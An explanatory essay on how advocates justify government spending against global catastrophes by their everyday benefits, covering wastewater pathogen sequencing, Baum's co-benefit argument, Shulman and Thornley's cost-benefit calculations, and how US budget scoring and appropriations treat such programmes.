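# Co-benefit framing and government funding for catastrophic-risk policy

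## What it means to fund catastrophe prevention for its everyday benefits

Co-benefit framing means asking a government to fund a measure that would make a worldwide catastrophe less likely, mainly by pointing to the good it does in ordinary years, such as better public health or a stronger economy. Advocates of spending on biosecurity (protection against dangerous pathogens, natural or engineered) and on the safety of artificial intelligence have argued this way, and some don't mention human extinction at all.

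Sewage testing is one example. People with a virus shed some of its genetic material, and much of that goes down the toilet, so a sample from a single treatment plant can carry traces of whatever is circulating among thousands or even millions of people. Laboratories have several ways of finding those traces. PCR copies a stretch of genetic code that the laboratory has chosen in advance, such as one from the measles virus, while metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in the sample. Adalja, Cicero and colleagues (2026) explain in *U.S. Genomic Surveillance*, a report from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, that PCR is faster, more sensitive and usually cheaper but cannot find a pathogen that nobody expected. Metagenomic sequencing can in principle find one, but it usually costs more and typically takes several days.

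One case for paying for this work starts from engineered pandemics. The Nucleic Acid Observatory Consortium (2021), in *A Global Nucleic Acid Observatory for Biodefense and Planetary Health*, proposed sequencing rivers and sewage worldwide. The consortium reasoned that any competent attacker would design a virus to lack the sequences that existing tests look for. However the virus is designed, fragments of its genome become exponentially more common in the water as an epidemic spreads, and the fragments from one organism rise together. A computer could flag the rising group by comparing fragments some 30 to 40 genetic letters long in each new sample with the historical baseline. Researchers could then piece the group together and identify the organism without knowing beforehand what to look for. The Observatory is now called SecureBio Detection, and SecureBio, in *Our Research on Wastewater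 Sequencing Sensitivity Now in The Lancet Microbe*, still gives its goal as catching novel pathogens before they spread widely.

The other case is about measles. In *ASM Requests Funding Support NWSS in FY2027* (2026), a letter to the members of Congress who lead on health spending, the American Society for Microbiology and 18 other organisations asked for at least $120 million for the National Wastewater Surveillance System, which is run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. The signatories described Mesa County, Colorado, where officials found measles in the sewage in August 2025, before doctors had reported many cases, and used the warning to add staff and advise the public. They also mentioned H5N1 bird flu, but not engineered viruses or extinction. In the spring of 2026, Senators Tim Scott, a Republican, and Cory Booker, a Democrat, introduced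 a bill to expand the network. The title of the press release from Scott's office, *Amid measles outbreak in South Carolina, Sen. Scott introduces bill*, suggests that he promoted it as a response to measles. By 1 December the United States had lost its measles elimination status, and lawmakers from both parties were supporting similar legislation, as The Sumter Item reported in *U.S. measles outbreak prompts bipartisan call for more wastewater testing* (2026).

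Many proposals cite both catastrophe prevention and everyday benefits. Simon Grimm of the Observatory wants up to $100 million a year for a federal metagenomic system. In *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics*, Grimm begins with the worry that AI will let more people design viruses, but also promises detailed information about seasonal disease and the prevention of hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In Britain, the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) tests a single sample for public health, biosecurity and antimicrobial resistance. According to UKHSA's *Sewage detectives* (2026), the £3 million for the programme's next phase came from the UK Integrated Security Fund, but the practical use the agency highlights is tracking norovirus, the winter vomiting bug.

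### Four reasons for the same spending

A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or any other event that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential. A pandemic that killed half the people on Earth would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt.

The importance of that difference depends largely on one's view of people who do not exist yet. Longtermism is the view that the long-run future matters so much that protecting it should be a leading moral priority. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, the philosophers Greaves and Tarsney discuss a strong version, which holds that the most important thing about our actions is their effect on the far future. On this view, extinction is far worse than the death of half of humanity because it also prevents future generations from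 existing.

A legislator can vote for a sewage-testing budget without believing anything of the sort. There are at least four separate reasons to do so:

1. Future generations. If an engineered pandemic ended humanity, nobody would be born afterwards, and early detection might prevent that.
2. The lives of people alive today. The same pandemic would kill present voters and their children. A government can count those deaths with cost-benefit analysis, its standard test for comparing a policy's gains and losses to present people in money, and the total can be large even when the probability is small.
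3. Smaller disasters of the same kind. A network that can spot the worst imaginable virus can also spot the next COVID-19. The research organisation RAND estimated that the existing US system could bring a net benefit of nearly $1,500 per person in the first year of a pandemic on that scale, according to the Washington Examiner's *CDC wastewater surveillance funding drying up*.
4. Gains that need no disaster at all. Norovirus comes round every winter, and hospitals can plan better if they know which strains are circulating. Ecologists would get a long record of what lives in and around the water, a benefit to which the Observatory's founders gave a whole section of their proposal.

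A co-benefit is a benefit that a catastrophe-reducing measure provides whether or not a catastrophe was coming. By this strict definition, only the norovirus data and the ecology on the list qualify. Advocates often use the word more loosely to include the savings from a milder pandemic, and sometimes even the lives of people alive today that a measure would save in a catastrophe.

This may look like a quibble, but I think it matters to whoever holds the budget.

 

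Norovirus data are available every year, and an auditor can check whether hospitals used them. Any savings in the next pandemic will come at an unknown date, if at all, and quite possibly after the legislator who voted for the funding has left office. An advocate who relies on those savings is still arguing for insurance rather than an everyday benefit.

Measles is hard to classify as an everyday or a catastrophic threat, because one case is routine work for a health department while a national resurgence looks more like a disaster. *Genotype-Specific Detection of Measles Virus Using Wastewater Surveillance* (Shafer, 2026) describes how sewage testing identified one of two unrelated cases in Wisconsin in February 2026. Adalja and colleagues group measles with influenza among the expected, frequent threats, which seems right for budget purposes because the benefit comes soon and people can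 see it.

The field borrowed both of its key terms. "Co-benefits" comes from climate policy research, where it means what a community gains from cutting greenhouse gases besides the cut itself, such as lower heating bills in more efficient buildings. "Mainstreaming" comes from disaster management, where planners found that protective measures often went ahead only as part of something a town was already doing. A town redrawing its development plan can allow for hurricane storm surge at the same time. For catastrophes, mainstreaming means building catastrophe reduction into programmes that already exist for other purposes. In the British sewage programme, for example, UKHSA covered the wastewater of around 25 million people by building on its existing polio sampling.

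### Baum's case for leaving the far future out

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, brought the two terms into the study of extinction and civilisational collapse. In *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity*, Baum (2015) calls the argument from the importance of the far future sound. But many people are not moved by it, so he examines how much can be done in practice without it.

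The evidence that people are unmoved by the far-future argument is suggestive at best. Baum cites a 1996 study by Johannesson and Johansson, whose respondents discounted lives saved 20 years later at 25% a year and lives saved 100 years later at 8% a year. At 8% a year, about 2,200 lives saved a century from now count as much as one life saved today (1.08^100 ≈ 2,200). If the same rate held for a few more centuries, lives saved then would count for almost nothing. But this is an extrapolation, and Baum concedes that none of the studies directly measured whether people accept the argument.

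Baum offers two alternatives to the far-future argument. The first is that most of the catastrophes could happen soon, so preventing them helps people who are alive now or soon will be. Richard Posner, the American judge and legal scholar, had already argued in 2004 that some measures against extinction are worth taking even for someone who values only the present generation and the next. The second alternative is co-benefits and mainstreaming, which Baum thinks can reach people who care only about their own community or themselves.

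The paper then goes through eight categories of risk. Four of them, slightly reworded, look like this:

| Risk | When it could strike | Co-benefits of acting | Costly action that may need the far-future argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemics | Near or far future | Other public health benefits | Aggressive quarantine |
| Emerging technologies | Near future only | Lower risks from other technologies | Giving the technology up |
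| Large-scale violence | Near or far future | Money, less small-scale violence | Immediate nuclear disarmament, at the risk of more small wars |
| Natural disasters | Near or far future | Protection from other disasters | Advanced refuges |

Baum defines a co-benefit as any benefit besides the target goal. Since the goal is to prevent the very largest catastrophes, reducing small-scale violence and protecting against other disasters both count. A stricter definition would exclude them because they are benefits only when some other harm would otherwise occur. Baum's definition is consistent, but it makes co-benefits look more plentiful than the stricter one would.

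Baum concludes that a large portion of the total risk, "probably a large majority", can be reduced by appealing to things people already care about. Baum makes a fairly strong case that almost all the identifiable risk is a risk to people living fairly soon, since very few of the identified dangers belong only to the distant future (the slow warming of the Sun is one). The claim that such appeals can reduce this risk has weaker support. Baum put no numbers on it and lists quantitative analysis as future work. A catastrophe that could happen soon may still be decades away, and Baum grants that people often care little even about that. A popular measure against a risk may also leave most of the risk in place. Better public health services would help in any pandemic, but a survey of this kind cannot establish how much they would help against a virus designed to evade them.

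According to Baum, some measures might be justifiable only by reference to the far future. Governments could blockade large islands such as Japan or the United Kingdom at the first alert of an outbreak, or even permanently. Engineers could try to drill around supervolcanoes and draw off the heat, which would yield some geothermal energy, but probably not nearly enough to cover the cost. Refuges that could survive without the Earth's surface would do little for most people now alive. Baum advises starting with the easy measures and turning to these later, if at all. But whether a measure needs a far-future justification depends on how likely the catastrophe is. A government that expected an engineered pandemic within ten years could justify closing its ports without considering its citizens' distant descendants.

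Near the end of the paper, Baum remarks that why people help the far future makes no difference to it, as long as they help. Whether that is true of government spending depends on whether the co-benefit framing has brought in money and whether it changes what the money buys.

Adalja and colleagues put CDC spending on genomic surveillance, most of it on wastewater testing, at about $360 million a year from 2020 to 2025. It fell to $155 million in 2026, and the president's request for 2027 is $70 million. The drop and the proposed cut came while measles was giving advocates a very strong everyday argument for the testing. Most of the earlier money was emergency funding, however, so the drop may be due more to the end of the COVID-19 emergency than to any weakness in that argument.

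Most existing US wastewater programmes look for familiar diseases, and most of those use PCR. Adalja and colleagues observe that a local health department is more likely to value measles detection, while a federal biodefence programme will put rarer and deadlier pathogens first. A network that a county bought for measles could therefore miss an engineered virus. In *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States*, Justen, Rushford and colleagues (2026) sequenced sewage from 27 sites serving 13 million people without targeting particular pathogens, and also tracked the ordinary rise and fall of COVID-19, influenza A and RSV, a common respiratory virus. Untargeted sequencing can serve both purposes if whoever funds the everyday monitoring is willing to pay for the more expensive method.

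## The cost-benefit case that leaves out future generations

Baum left the cost-benefit calculations for later work. Ten years later, catastrophic-risk researcher Carl Shulman and philosopher Elliott Thornley did them for the United States in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). They argue that the US government should spend far more on preventing nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters because these could kill Americans alive today. Their case does not depend on future generations mattering at all.

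### What governments pay to save a life

A government choosing between a vaccine stockpile and a safer motorway needs a price for safety. Economists use the value of a statistical life, which is the total a population would pay for many small reductions in risk that together are expected to save one life. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $14.2 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. That is the current American figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates for changes in prices and incomes. US agencies mostly infer such values from how much more employers pay for dangerous work, while European agencies tend to ask people in surveys what they would pay.

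Analysts also discount benefits, counting them for less the later they arrive. At 7% a year, a benefit ten years away counts for about half as much as the same benefit today, one fifty years away for about a thirtieth, and one a century away for less than an eight-hundredth. Benefits to people born in the next century therefore add almost nothing to the total, whatever anyone thinks of those people's moral importance.

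The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, sets the rules for federal programmes. OMB's *Guidelines and Discount Rates for Benefit-Cost Analysis of Federal Programs* (1992) tells agencies to subtract a programme's total discounted costs from its total discounted benefits, and generally to avoid programmes for which the result is negative.

### From a tenth of a point to $646 billion

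Shulman and Thornley propose measures over a decade, including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, safer laboratories, arms control, research on AI safety and a national Nucleic Acid Observatory. Their cost-benefit calculation has five steps.

1. The measures lower the probability of a global catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points, for example from 1.85% to 1.75%.
2. A global catastrophe, as they define it, kills at least 5 billion of a world population below 9 billion. Each American would then have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in it, so the measures lower each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
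3. Across 330 million Americans, that comes to 181,500 lives in expectation.
4. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range in 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. If the whole benefit arrives at the end of the decade, discounting at 7% reduces it to $646 billion.

They put the cost at under $400 billion and treat all of it as due on the first day, so the package passes.

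The figure of 181,500 lives saved is an average over two outcomes. In 999 cases out of 1,000 the measures prevent no global catastrophe, and in the remaining case they save about 183 million Americans. Cost-benefit analysis treats this as equivalent to saving 181,500 people for certain. The package costs each American about $1,200 over ten years and reduces their risk of dying by 1 in 1,800. People make trades of roughly that size when they take a riskier job for better pay.

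Shulman and Thornley calculate that about 80% of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would belong to people who were alive in 2025. Those life-years alone are worth about $517 billion, so the benefit exceeds the cost even without counting anyone born later.

The $400 billion is rounded up from $319.6 billion. More than half of that is the Biden administration's 2023 request for pandemic preparedness and biodefence, doubled to cover ten years. The observatory accounts for another $122.4 billion. AI safety and governance get up to $10 billion, about 3% of the budget, although Shulman and Thornley assume that AI contributes more than half of the risk. Some of their cost estimates may be too high. Shulman and Thornley allow $10.4 billion a year to run the observatory, while Grimm's federal metagenomic system, which is presumably much smaller, would cost at most a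 hundredth of that.

They regard the $646 billion as a deliberately low estimate. Their best guess is that the package would cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which by the same method would make it worth about eight times its cost. Also using the Department of Transportation's main 2021 figure of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate raises the benefit to about $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost. None of these figures includes the value of preventing disasters that kill fewer than 5 billion people.

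Health economists often value a year of healthy life instead of a whole life, and by that measure the benefit exceeds the cost by less. At $100,000 a year, the 0.1-point reduction is worth $412 billion, just above the cost. At $50,000, a threshold that American researchers still often cite, it is worth half as much, and the package as a whole costs more than it is worth. Shulman and Thornley reply that the $50,000 figure dates from the mid-1990s and never had much justification, and they think many of the individual measures would be worth their cost even at that threshold.

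A separate argument for the pandemic measures relies only on events that have precedents. In October 2020 the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated that COVID-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have happened about once a century, which suggests a risk of 1% a year. Reducing the risk by a fifth, to 0.8%, would be worth 0.2% of $16 trillion, or $32 billion a year. The pandemic measures on the list would cost about $30 billion a year.

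This looks like the best part of the case to put to a legislator, because everyone in Congress has lived through COVID-19. But the margin is narrow. The measures have to prevent about 19% of such pandemics to break even, and Shulman and Thornley say only that a 20% cut "seems easily achievable". There is some room for error, since Cutler and Summers assumed 625,000 American deaths and the confirmed total later passed 1.2 million.

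### How much rests on judgement

The risk estimates come mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 10% from AI and 3% from engineered pandemics. For nuclear war, Shulman and Thornley use Ord's 5% estimate for a full-scale war, not his 0.1% estimate for one that permanently destroys humanity's potential. Treating the three risks as independent gives a 17% chance of at least one catastrophe per century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant.

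Nobody can check these numbers against a track record, because no event has killed 5 billion people. To count every full-scale nuclear war as a global catastrophe, Shulman and Thornley also have to assume that smoke from burning cities would ruin harvests and starve billions. They cite an estimate of 5.5 billion expected deaths from a war between the United States and Russia, but Shulman expects a less severe nuclear winter. They also grant that this decade may be safer than later ones. But they leave out engineered pandemics that would kill billions without ending civilisation, and including those would raise the total.

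Ord's estimates don't actually appear in the five steps, which start from a reduction of 0.1 points whatever the initial risk. What they do is make 0.1 points look modest, about a twentieth of the total. On the cautious figures the package breaks even at a reduction of 0.062 points, and how hard that is to achieve depends on how much risk there is to remove:

| Risk of a global catastrophe this decade | Share of the risk the package must remove to break even |
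|---|---|
| 1.85% (Ord's three estimates combined) | 3% |
| 0.81% (the same without AI) | 8% |
| 0.5% | 12% |
| 0.1% | 62% |
| Below 0.062% | Impossible |

Someone who thinks Ord's estimate of the total risk is ten times too high can still support the package, but only if they believe it would remove a third of the risk.

The 0.1-point figure is also a judgement, and a more important one. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining an enormous number of worlds that fit everything we know about our own, and asking in what share of them the measures would prevent a global catastrophe this decade. They think the answer is at least 1 in 1,000 and call this "a low bar". It may be, but they give no model of how each measure reduces the risk, and if the true answer is 1 in 2,000, the package costs more than it is worth.

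Ord, commenting on a draft of the chapter, was sympathetic to the project but doubted that the numbers would lead to much funding, because officials usually frown on large spending decisions that depend on speculative estimates. Thornley agreed that this was a major problem, but wondered whether it would help to stress that an unbiased guess is as likely to be too low as too high. That isn't quite right here, because if the measures most likely do very little but have a small chance of doing a great deal, a correct estimate of their average effect will usually be higher than their actual effect. Cost-benefit analysis needs only the average, so the argument still holds, but an official has good reason to ask how anyone knows that the guess is unbiased.

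Ord's other objection is stronger against the cautious version. A government can fund only part of the package, and cost-benefit analysis applies to each part. Suppose half the money achieves 80% of the risk reduction. The first $200 billion then buys about $517 billion in benefits, and the second $200 billion buys only $129 billion. A government following the rules would fund the first half and drop the second. Shulman and Thornley themselves say that catastrophe-preventing measures tend to make one another less effective, so diminishing returns of this kind are likely.

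Thornley replied that the cautious version combines several pessimistic assumptions, and that with more reasonable ones each measure would plausibly pass a cost-benefit test. On the $8 trillion estimate, even the weaker half in the example is worth $1.6 trillion. I think the reply works, but it means that the cautious inputs can justify only a smaller programme, and that readers must accept the less cautious ones to justify the full $400 billion.

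### The rates now in force, and smaller countries

Shulman and Thornley chose a 7% discount rate, the highest that US regulators were then required to use. It is now the standard rate for federal spending, because OMB's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) revoked a 2023 revision of the spending rules and restored the 1992 version, whose base case is 7% after inflation. In March, OMB (2026) published much lower rates, between 1.1% and 2.0% after inflation, but these apply to leases and cost-effectiveness studies, not to cost-benefit analysis of public investment.

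Discount rates for regulatory analysis also rose. The White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025) ordered OMB to replace its 2023 guidance, which had a default rate of 2%, with the 2003 version, which uses 3% and 7%. OMB did so in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

The value of a statistical life has since risen to $14.2 million. At that value and a 7% discount rate, the 0.1-point reduction is worth about $1.3 trillion, more than three times the estimated cost, although inflation will have raised the cost too. Over a single decade, the discount rate affects the benefit less than the size of the risk reduction does. Lowering the rate from 7% to 2% increases the benefit by about 60%, while a reduction of 0.5 points instead of 0.1 multiplies it by five.

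A country's size strongly affects the cost-benefit case, because each government mostly counts benefits to its own citizens. The US Office of Management and Budget tells analysts to focus on benefits to Americans and to report effects abroad separately. Yet preventing a global catastrophe would save people everywhere, more than 95% of them foreigners.

Ord made this point about Britain. It has about 69 million people, so a 0.1-point reduction saves about 38,000 of them in expectation. At Ord's figure of roughly £2 million per life, that is worth about £77 billion before discounting. The 2022 edition of the Green Book, the UK Treasury's manual for appraising spending, sets a discount rate of 3.5% for most purposes and 1.5% for risks to life and health. Over ten years, the first rate reduces the benefit to £54 billion and the second to £66 billion. The American package would cost roughly £300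 billion.

Britain therefore couldn't justify buying the whole package alone, because the benefits to it would fall short of the cost by a factor of four to six. Ord put the shortfall at about 25, apparently by comparing the British value of a life with the $11.8 million figure instead of the $7 million in the main calculation. Britain could still justify some individual measures. On the undiscounted figure, it could spend up to £770 million on anything that lowered the risk by a thousandth of a percentage point.

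Shulman and Thornley's answer is for countries to share the cost. A measure that cost $1 trillion and cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States on the cautious figures, but well worth it for a coalition. Ord replied that such agreements are notoriously hard to reach, and that relying on them weakens the case. Thornley cited the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-destroying chemicals, as grounds for optimism. Cass Sunstein argues that the treaty succeeded partly because cutting those chemicals would have benefited the United States even if it had acted alone. This is encouraging for American participation but less so for British participation, because Britain would gain from the package only if others paid most of the cost.

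### Would counting future generations prove too much?

If a measure's benefits to people alive today don't justify its cost, a government could also count the people who would never be born after an extinction. There might be so many of them that almost any measure would pass. Shulman and Thornley say that the best-known longtermist argument "overshoots" because, if it would be an overwhelming moral loss for future generations never to exist, then it is worth imposing extreme costs on people now for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction.

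Shulman and Thornley describe what following this argument could mean in practice. A government might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from any technology that carried even a very small existential risk. It might build underground colonies whose residents lived permanently cut off from everyone else and trained to restart civilisation. To pay for this, it would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks. No democracy would adopt such a policy and keep it, so Shulman and Thornley conclude that governments cannot use the argument to guide catastrophe policy. Cost-benefit analysis limits spending to what citizens are willing to pay, so it counts future generations only to the extent that people alive now would willingly pay to help them.

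Ord accepted that wildly unpopular policies are a bad idea and denied that longtermism leads to them. Many moral views treat extinction as especially bad without counting up trillions of possible lives. One is Edmund Burke's idea that society is a partnership between the dead, the living and the unborn, and no generation would want to be the one that breaks it. Someone who thinks people matter equally whenever they live can still believe in limits on what a government may demand. Similarly, most people think foreigners matter as much as their compatriots, but few conclude that the state should take nearly everything citizens own and send it abroad.

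He also doubted that anybody was seriously proposing to overshoot. In *The Precipice*, Ord suggested increasing spending on existential risk at least a hundredfold, from less than a thousandth of 1% of world output, and perhaps aiming for 1% in the long run. Shulman and Thornley's package would cost $40 billion a year, or about 0.2% of American output, which is between the two levels Ord suggested.

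Thornley's response was narrower than the chapter's rhetoric. He said that the overshoot charge applied to the best-known longtermist argument but not to others. Those other arguments, though, don't help a government decide when to stop spending. A finance ministry needs to know how much risk reduction to demand for each billion it spends, and it can't work that out from the claim that "extinction would break a partnership of the generations".

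This seems to me the strongest argument for the cost-benefit approach, and it holds even if Ord is right that no longtermist wants underground colonies. But the advantage is smaller than it looks, because cost-benefit analysis sets a precise price for reducing risk by one point, while a ministry still has to guess how many points its spending will achieve.

The two also disagreed over the word "democratically". Ord thought it wrong to suggest that advocacy for future people is undemocratic, since voters elect leaders partly to act on moral ideals, and admire some of them for doing so before the public was ready. Thornley said he had no objection to such advocacy. What he objected to was governments going far beyond what the public would willingly pay. (He and Shulman want longtermists to bind themselves to that limit in politics, and claim that a policy within it would reduce existential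 risk by almost as much as a far more expensive one built on the longtermist argument.)

Finally, Ord worried that cost-benefit analysis is a poor way to persuade people. It may move civil servants who have to apply such tests, but it bores many voters and politicians and repels others. Thornley answered that the analysis is for deciding which measures deserve money, and that advocates can defend those measures in other ways, such as by pointing to their everyday benefits.

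### Adding the everyday benefits

Co-benefits can also go into the calculation itself, where they lower the amount of risk reduction that a measure has to achieve. Let C be what the measure costs, B its everyday benefits and L the value of each percentage point of risk removed, all after discounting. If the measure removes r points, it is worth funding when B + L × r is at least C. The break-even reduction is therefore

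r = (C − B) / L

Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures value a reduction in risk of a tenth of a percentage point at $646 billion, which makes L about $6.46 trillion. If C is $400 billion, the package must reduce the risk by 0.062 percentage points to break even with no co-benefits, or by 0.031 with $200 billion of co-benefits. Once co-benefits reach $400 billion, the break-even reduction is zero, so the package passes the cost-benefit test without any evidence that it reduces the risk of catastrophe.

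Co-benefits appeal strongly to advocates because a measure with large enough everyday benefits can pass a cost-benefit test on those alone. The result then doesn't depend on the most speculative number in the argument, Ord's disputed estimates, or Britain's small population. But a measure that does nothing about catastrophes can pass the same test just as easily.

Analysts can recover some of the lost information by comparing versions of a measure. Suppose a $400 billion programme yields $400 billion of everyday benefits, and a stripped-down version yields the same benefits for $250 billion. The extra $150 billion buys only protection against catastrophe, and it has to remove 0.023 points of risk to be worthwhile. A county faces the same kind of choice in sewage testing if it could get its measles warnings from cheap PCR and has to decide whether to pay for metagenomic sequencing. OMB asks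 for this kind of comparison in its rules, which require analysts to examine alternative ways of reaching the same objective and to count only the benefits that a programme adds.

The same rules restrict what can go into B. Better health and a hospital's savings on staff count. The knock-on jobs and output that government spending supposedly creates do not, because analysts should generally assume that the workers would otherwise have been employed elsewhere. An advocate may persuade a senator by promising 5,000 jobs, but those jobs don't help the measure pass OMB's test.

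Disaster planners have their own version of this accounting, called the triple dividend, which the Overseas Development Institute, a British think tank, and the World Bank set out in 2015. The first dividend is the losses a project prevents when disaster strikes. The second is the extra investment people make because they feel safer, as when a farmer behind a new flood wall buys better equipment. The third is any other benefit the project provides, as when a cyclone shelter serves as a school for the rest of the year. A conventional appraisal that counts only avoided losses would leave out the second and third dividends, which can occur even without a disaster.

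In *Strengthening the Investment Case for Climate Adaptation* (2025), the World Resources Institute, an environmental research organisation, applied the method to 320 investments worth $133 billion across 12 countries. It found that each dollar could return more than $10 over ten years, or about $1.4 trillion in total. Most of these returns are planners' projections from project appraisals, not later measurements, and the total includes both avoided losses and gains that occur even without a disaster.

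The method doesn't apply neatly to global catastrophes. Floods are common enough for planners to estimate their frequency, and a farmer can see the flood wall. But it is hard to imagine a business expanding because the chance of an engineered pandemic has fallen by a hundredth of a percentage point. Most of the case for spending therefore depends on the third dividend, the co-benefit in the strict sense.

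High discount rates make these quick returns even more important. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) pays for projects that protect communities from disasters, and it considers a project cost-effective when the benefits exceed the costs, according to FEMA's *Benefit-Cost Analysis*. After OMB restored the 1992 rules, FEMA's discount rate rose from 3.1% to 7% for every project it had not yet funded, the floodplain managers' association ASFPM reported in *FEMA Rolls Back BCA Rates for Mitigation Projects*. A flood wall that prevents $1 million of damage a year for 50 years is worth about $25 million at the old rate and $14 million at the new one. In April 2026, the consultancy Tidal Basin told applicants in *Benefit-Cost Analysis (BCA) Updates* that their projects would now have to show "stronger, more immediate benefits".

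## How a benefit becomes a line in a government budget

Shulman and Thornley's package could pass the White House's cost-benefit test and still receive no funding. A 1993 executive order requires US agencies to weigh costs against benefits before they issue a major regulation, but no rule requires Congress to apply the test when it allocates money, so it can also fund programmes that nobody has analysed.

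A programme needs the support of several groups of officials and politicians in turn, and they don't all care about the same benefits. A national network for detecting pathogens in sewage and in travellers arriving from abroad has been going through this process for the 2027 budget.

### The agency and the White House

Officials at the CDC start preparing their budget request about a year before the money is due. They send it through their parent department, Health and Human Services, to OMB, which replies with its own figures. The agency can appeal, but OMB works for the president, and its staff have to fit every department's requests under one total. A proposal does well at this stage if it serves something the president already wants.

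CDC's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriation Committees* for 2027 includes an extra $45 million for Biothreat Radar, which would sequence samples from arriving travellers and expand metagenomic testing at home. The agency presents it mainly as a security measure against natural, accidental and deliberate threats. There is also some evidence of an everyday benefit, since in June 2025 the traveller programme became the first in the world to detect a new branch of seasonal flu. Yet in the same request, the White House proposed to more than halve preparedness grants to health departments, which would respond to the threats detected.

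NOTUS reported in *RFK Jr. Touted a CDC Biosurveillance Program That Doesn’t Appear to Exist* that Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had cited Biothreat Radar as an example of what the CDC can do, although the program did not appear to exist yet.

A president's request can also be far from what agencies think they need. Federal health agencies estimate that BARDA, the office that pays companies to develop vaccines and drugs for emergencies, needs $13.7 billion in 2027, up from $1.8 billion in 2026, according to CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*. The president instead requested a cut to BARDA's main budget line.

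### Permission to spend

In Congress, an authorisation is a law that permits a programme, and an appropriation is a separate law, written by different committees, that funds it. The authorising committees for public health are Energy and Commerce in the House, and Health, Education, Labor and Pensions in the Senate. Their members build their reputations by passing health bills, so they look for problems that both parties recognise, and measles fits that description much better than an engineered virus.

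Scott and Booker's PREDICT Act would direct the CDC to give states and cities grants for sewage testing and to write a national plan for using the results as an early warning. A House bill, the SEWER Act, would authorise $150 million a year for the network through 2030, according to The Sick Times' *Wastewater testing is vital for public health* (2026). Neither bill would itself fund any testing, and the $150 million is a recommendation to a different committee.

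The CDC may not need the permission. It lists the legal authority for its infectious-disease work as permanent, and it built the sewage-monitoring network before either bill existed.

### What a budget score leaves out

When a committee approves a bill, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), Congress's non-partisan budget agency, estimates the bill's effect on the federal budget. American Action Forum's *CBO Scoring of Preventive Health Measures* points out that this estimate, or score, covers only the government's own costs and savings, so it is not a cost-benefit analysis. The Department of Transportation's analysts value saving a life at $14.2 million, but a score gives saving a life no value in itself and can count it as a cost if the survivor goes on to draw a pension.

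The Congressional Budget Office scores prevention by estimating what a vaccine or screening test costs for everyone who gets it, then subtracting what the government saves on people who avoid the disease or get treatment earlier. The costs usually exceed the savings, since a government may have to pay for thousands of tests to catch one illness. About 80% of the preventive medical services that researchers have studied raised total health spending.

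By long-standing convention, CBO also leaves out most effects on the wider economy. It acknowledged that a COVID-19 vaccine could speed up the recovery and raise tax revenue, but said its estimates generally wouldn't reflect this. Its score for a measure that prevented another such pandemic would therefore omit most of the damage avoided, which Cutler and Summers put at $16 trillion for COVID-19.

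The estimates usually cover ten years, because Congress's budget enforcement rules generally apply to that period. Suppose a programme costs $100 million a year and saves the government $250 million a year, but only from the eleventh year. A ten-year estimate would show a net cost of $1 billion, even though the programme would save a net $2 billion over thirty years.

Members of both parties have tried to lengthen the budget window for preventive health. The House Budget Committee approved a 30-year version in February 2024, according to CBO's *H.R. 766, Dr. Michael C. Burgess Preventive Health Savings Act* (2024), but it did not become law. Two Republican and two Democratic-aligned senators introduced the U.S. Senate's *Preventive Health Savings Act* (2025) in November 2025. It would require CBO to say whether a bill saves money in years 11 to 30, but only if the leaders of both parties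 on two committees asked. Congress could not use the answer to enforce its budget rules. A House version has been with the Budget Committee since July 2025, and CongressDocket's *Preventive Health Savings Act* (2025) shows no action since. Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends in early January unless it passes them first.

Roll Call's *Lawmakers push changes to CBO scoring for preventive health* (2024) reported that committees can already ask for longer estimates but rarely do. A spokesperson for Diana DeGette, a sponsor in 2024, said an optional long-term score can leave a committee arguing about which score to use.

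A longer window would probably help a diabetes programme more than a pathogen network. If a severe pandemic has a 1% chance of starting each year, the chance of at least one is about 10% over ten years and 26% over thirty. But the network's total running costs would triple, so its benefits would hardly improve relative to its costs. Leaving out economic damage weakens the case for the network more than the short window does.

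A poor CBO score would also do less harm to sewage testing than to a new Medicare benefit, because the score's deficit figure counts spending that a law triggers by itself but not spending that depends on a later appropriation. CBO lists that spending separately.

### The subcommittee with the money

The appropriations subcommittees for labour, health and education, one in each chamber, fund the CDC. They work under a ceiling, which the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* gives as $209.9 billion in base funding for 2027. Sewage testing competes for that money with schools, job training and medical research. The subcommittees' leaders answer to colleagues for staying under the ceiling and to voters for what reaches their states. A benefit helps most here if a member can show it to voters at home before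 the next election. ASM sent its letter, with its story of measles in Mesa County, to the leaders of these two subcommittees.

A budget line needs a dollar figure. For 2027 the Senate committee defines a "program, project, and activity" as any item with an amount in an appropriations act or its accompanying committee reports. The House draft encourages the CDC to continue sewage testing but names no amount, so the CDC could comply by spending very little. Ladyzhets (2026) reported in *Congress’ latest 2027 budget drafts mention Long COVID and ME* that advocates for people with long COVID and ME, a related illness, got a similar result in the Senate draft. Senators urged one agency to invest in long COVID research and added $1 million for care, but left out the $50 million that ME groups wanted.

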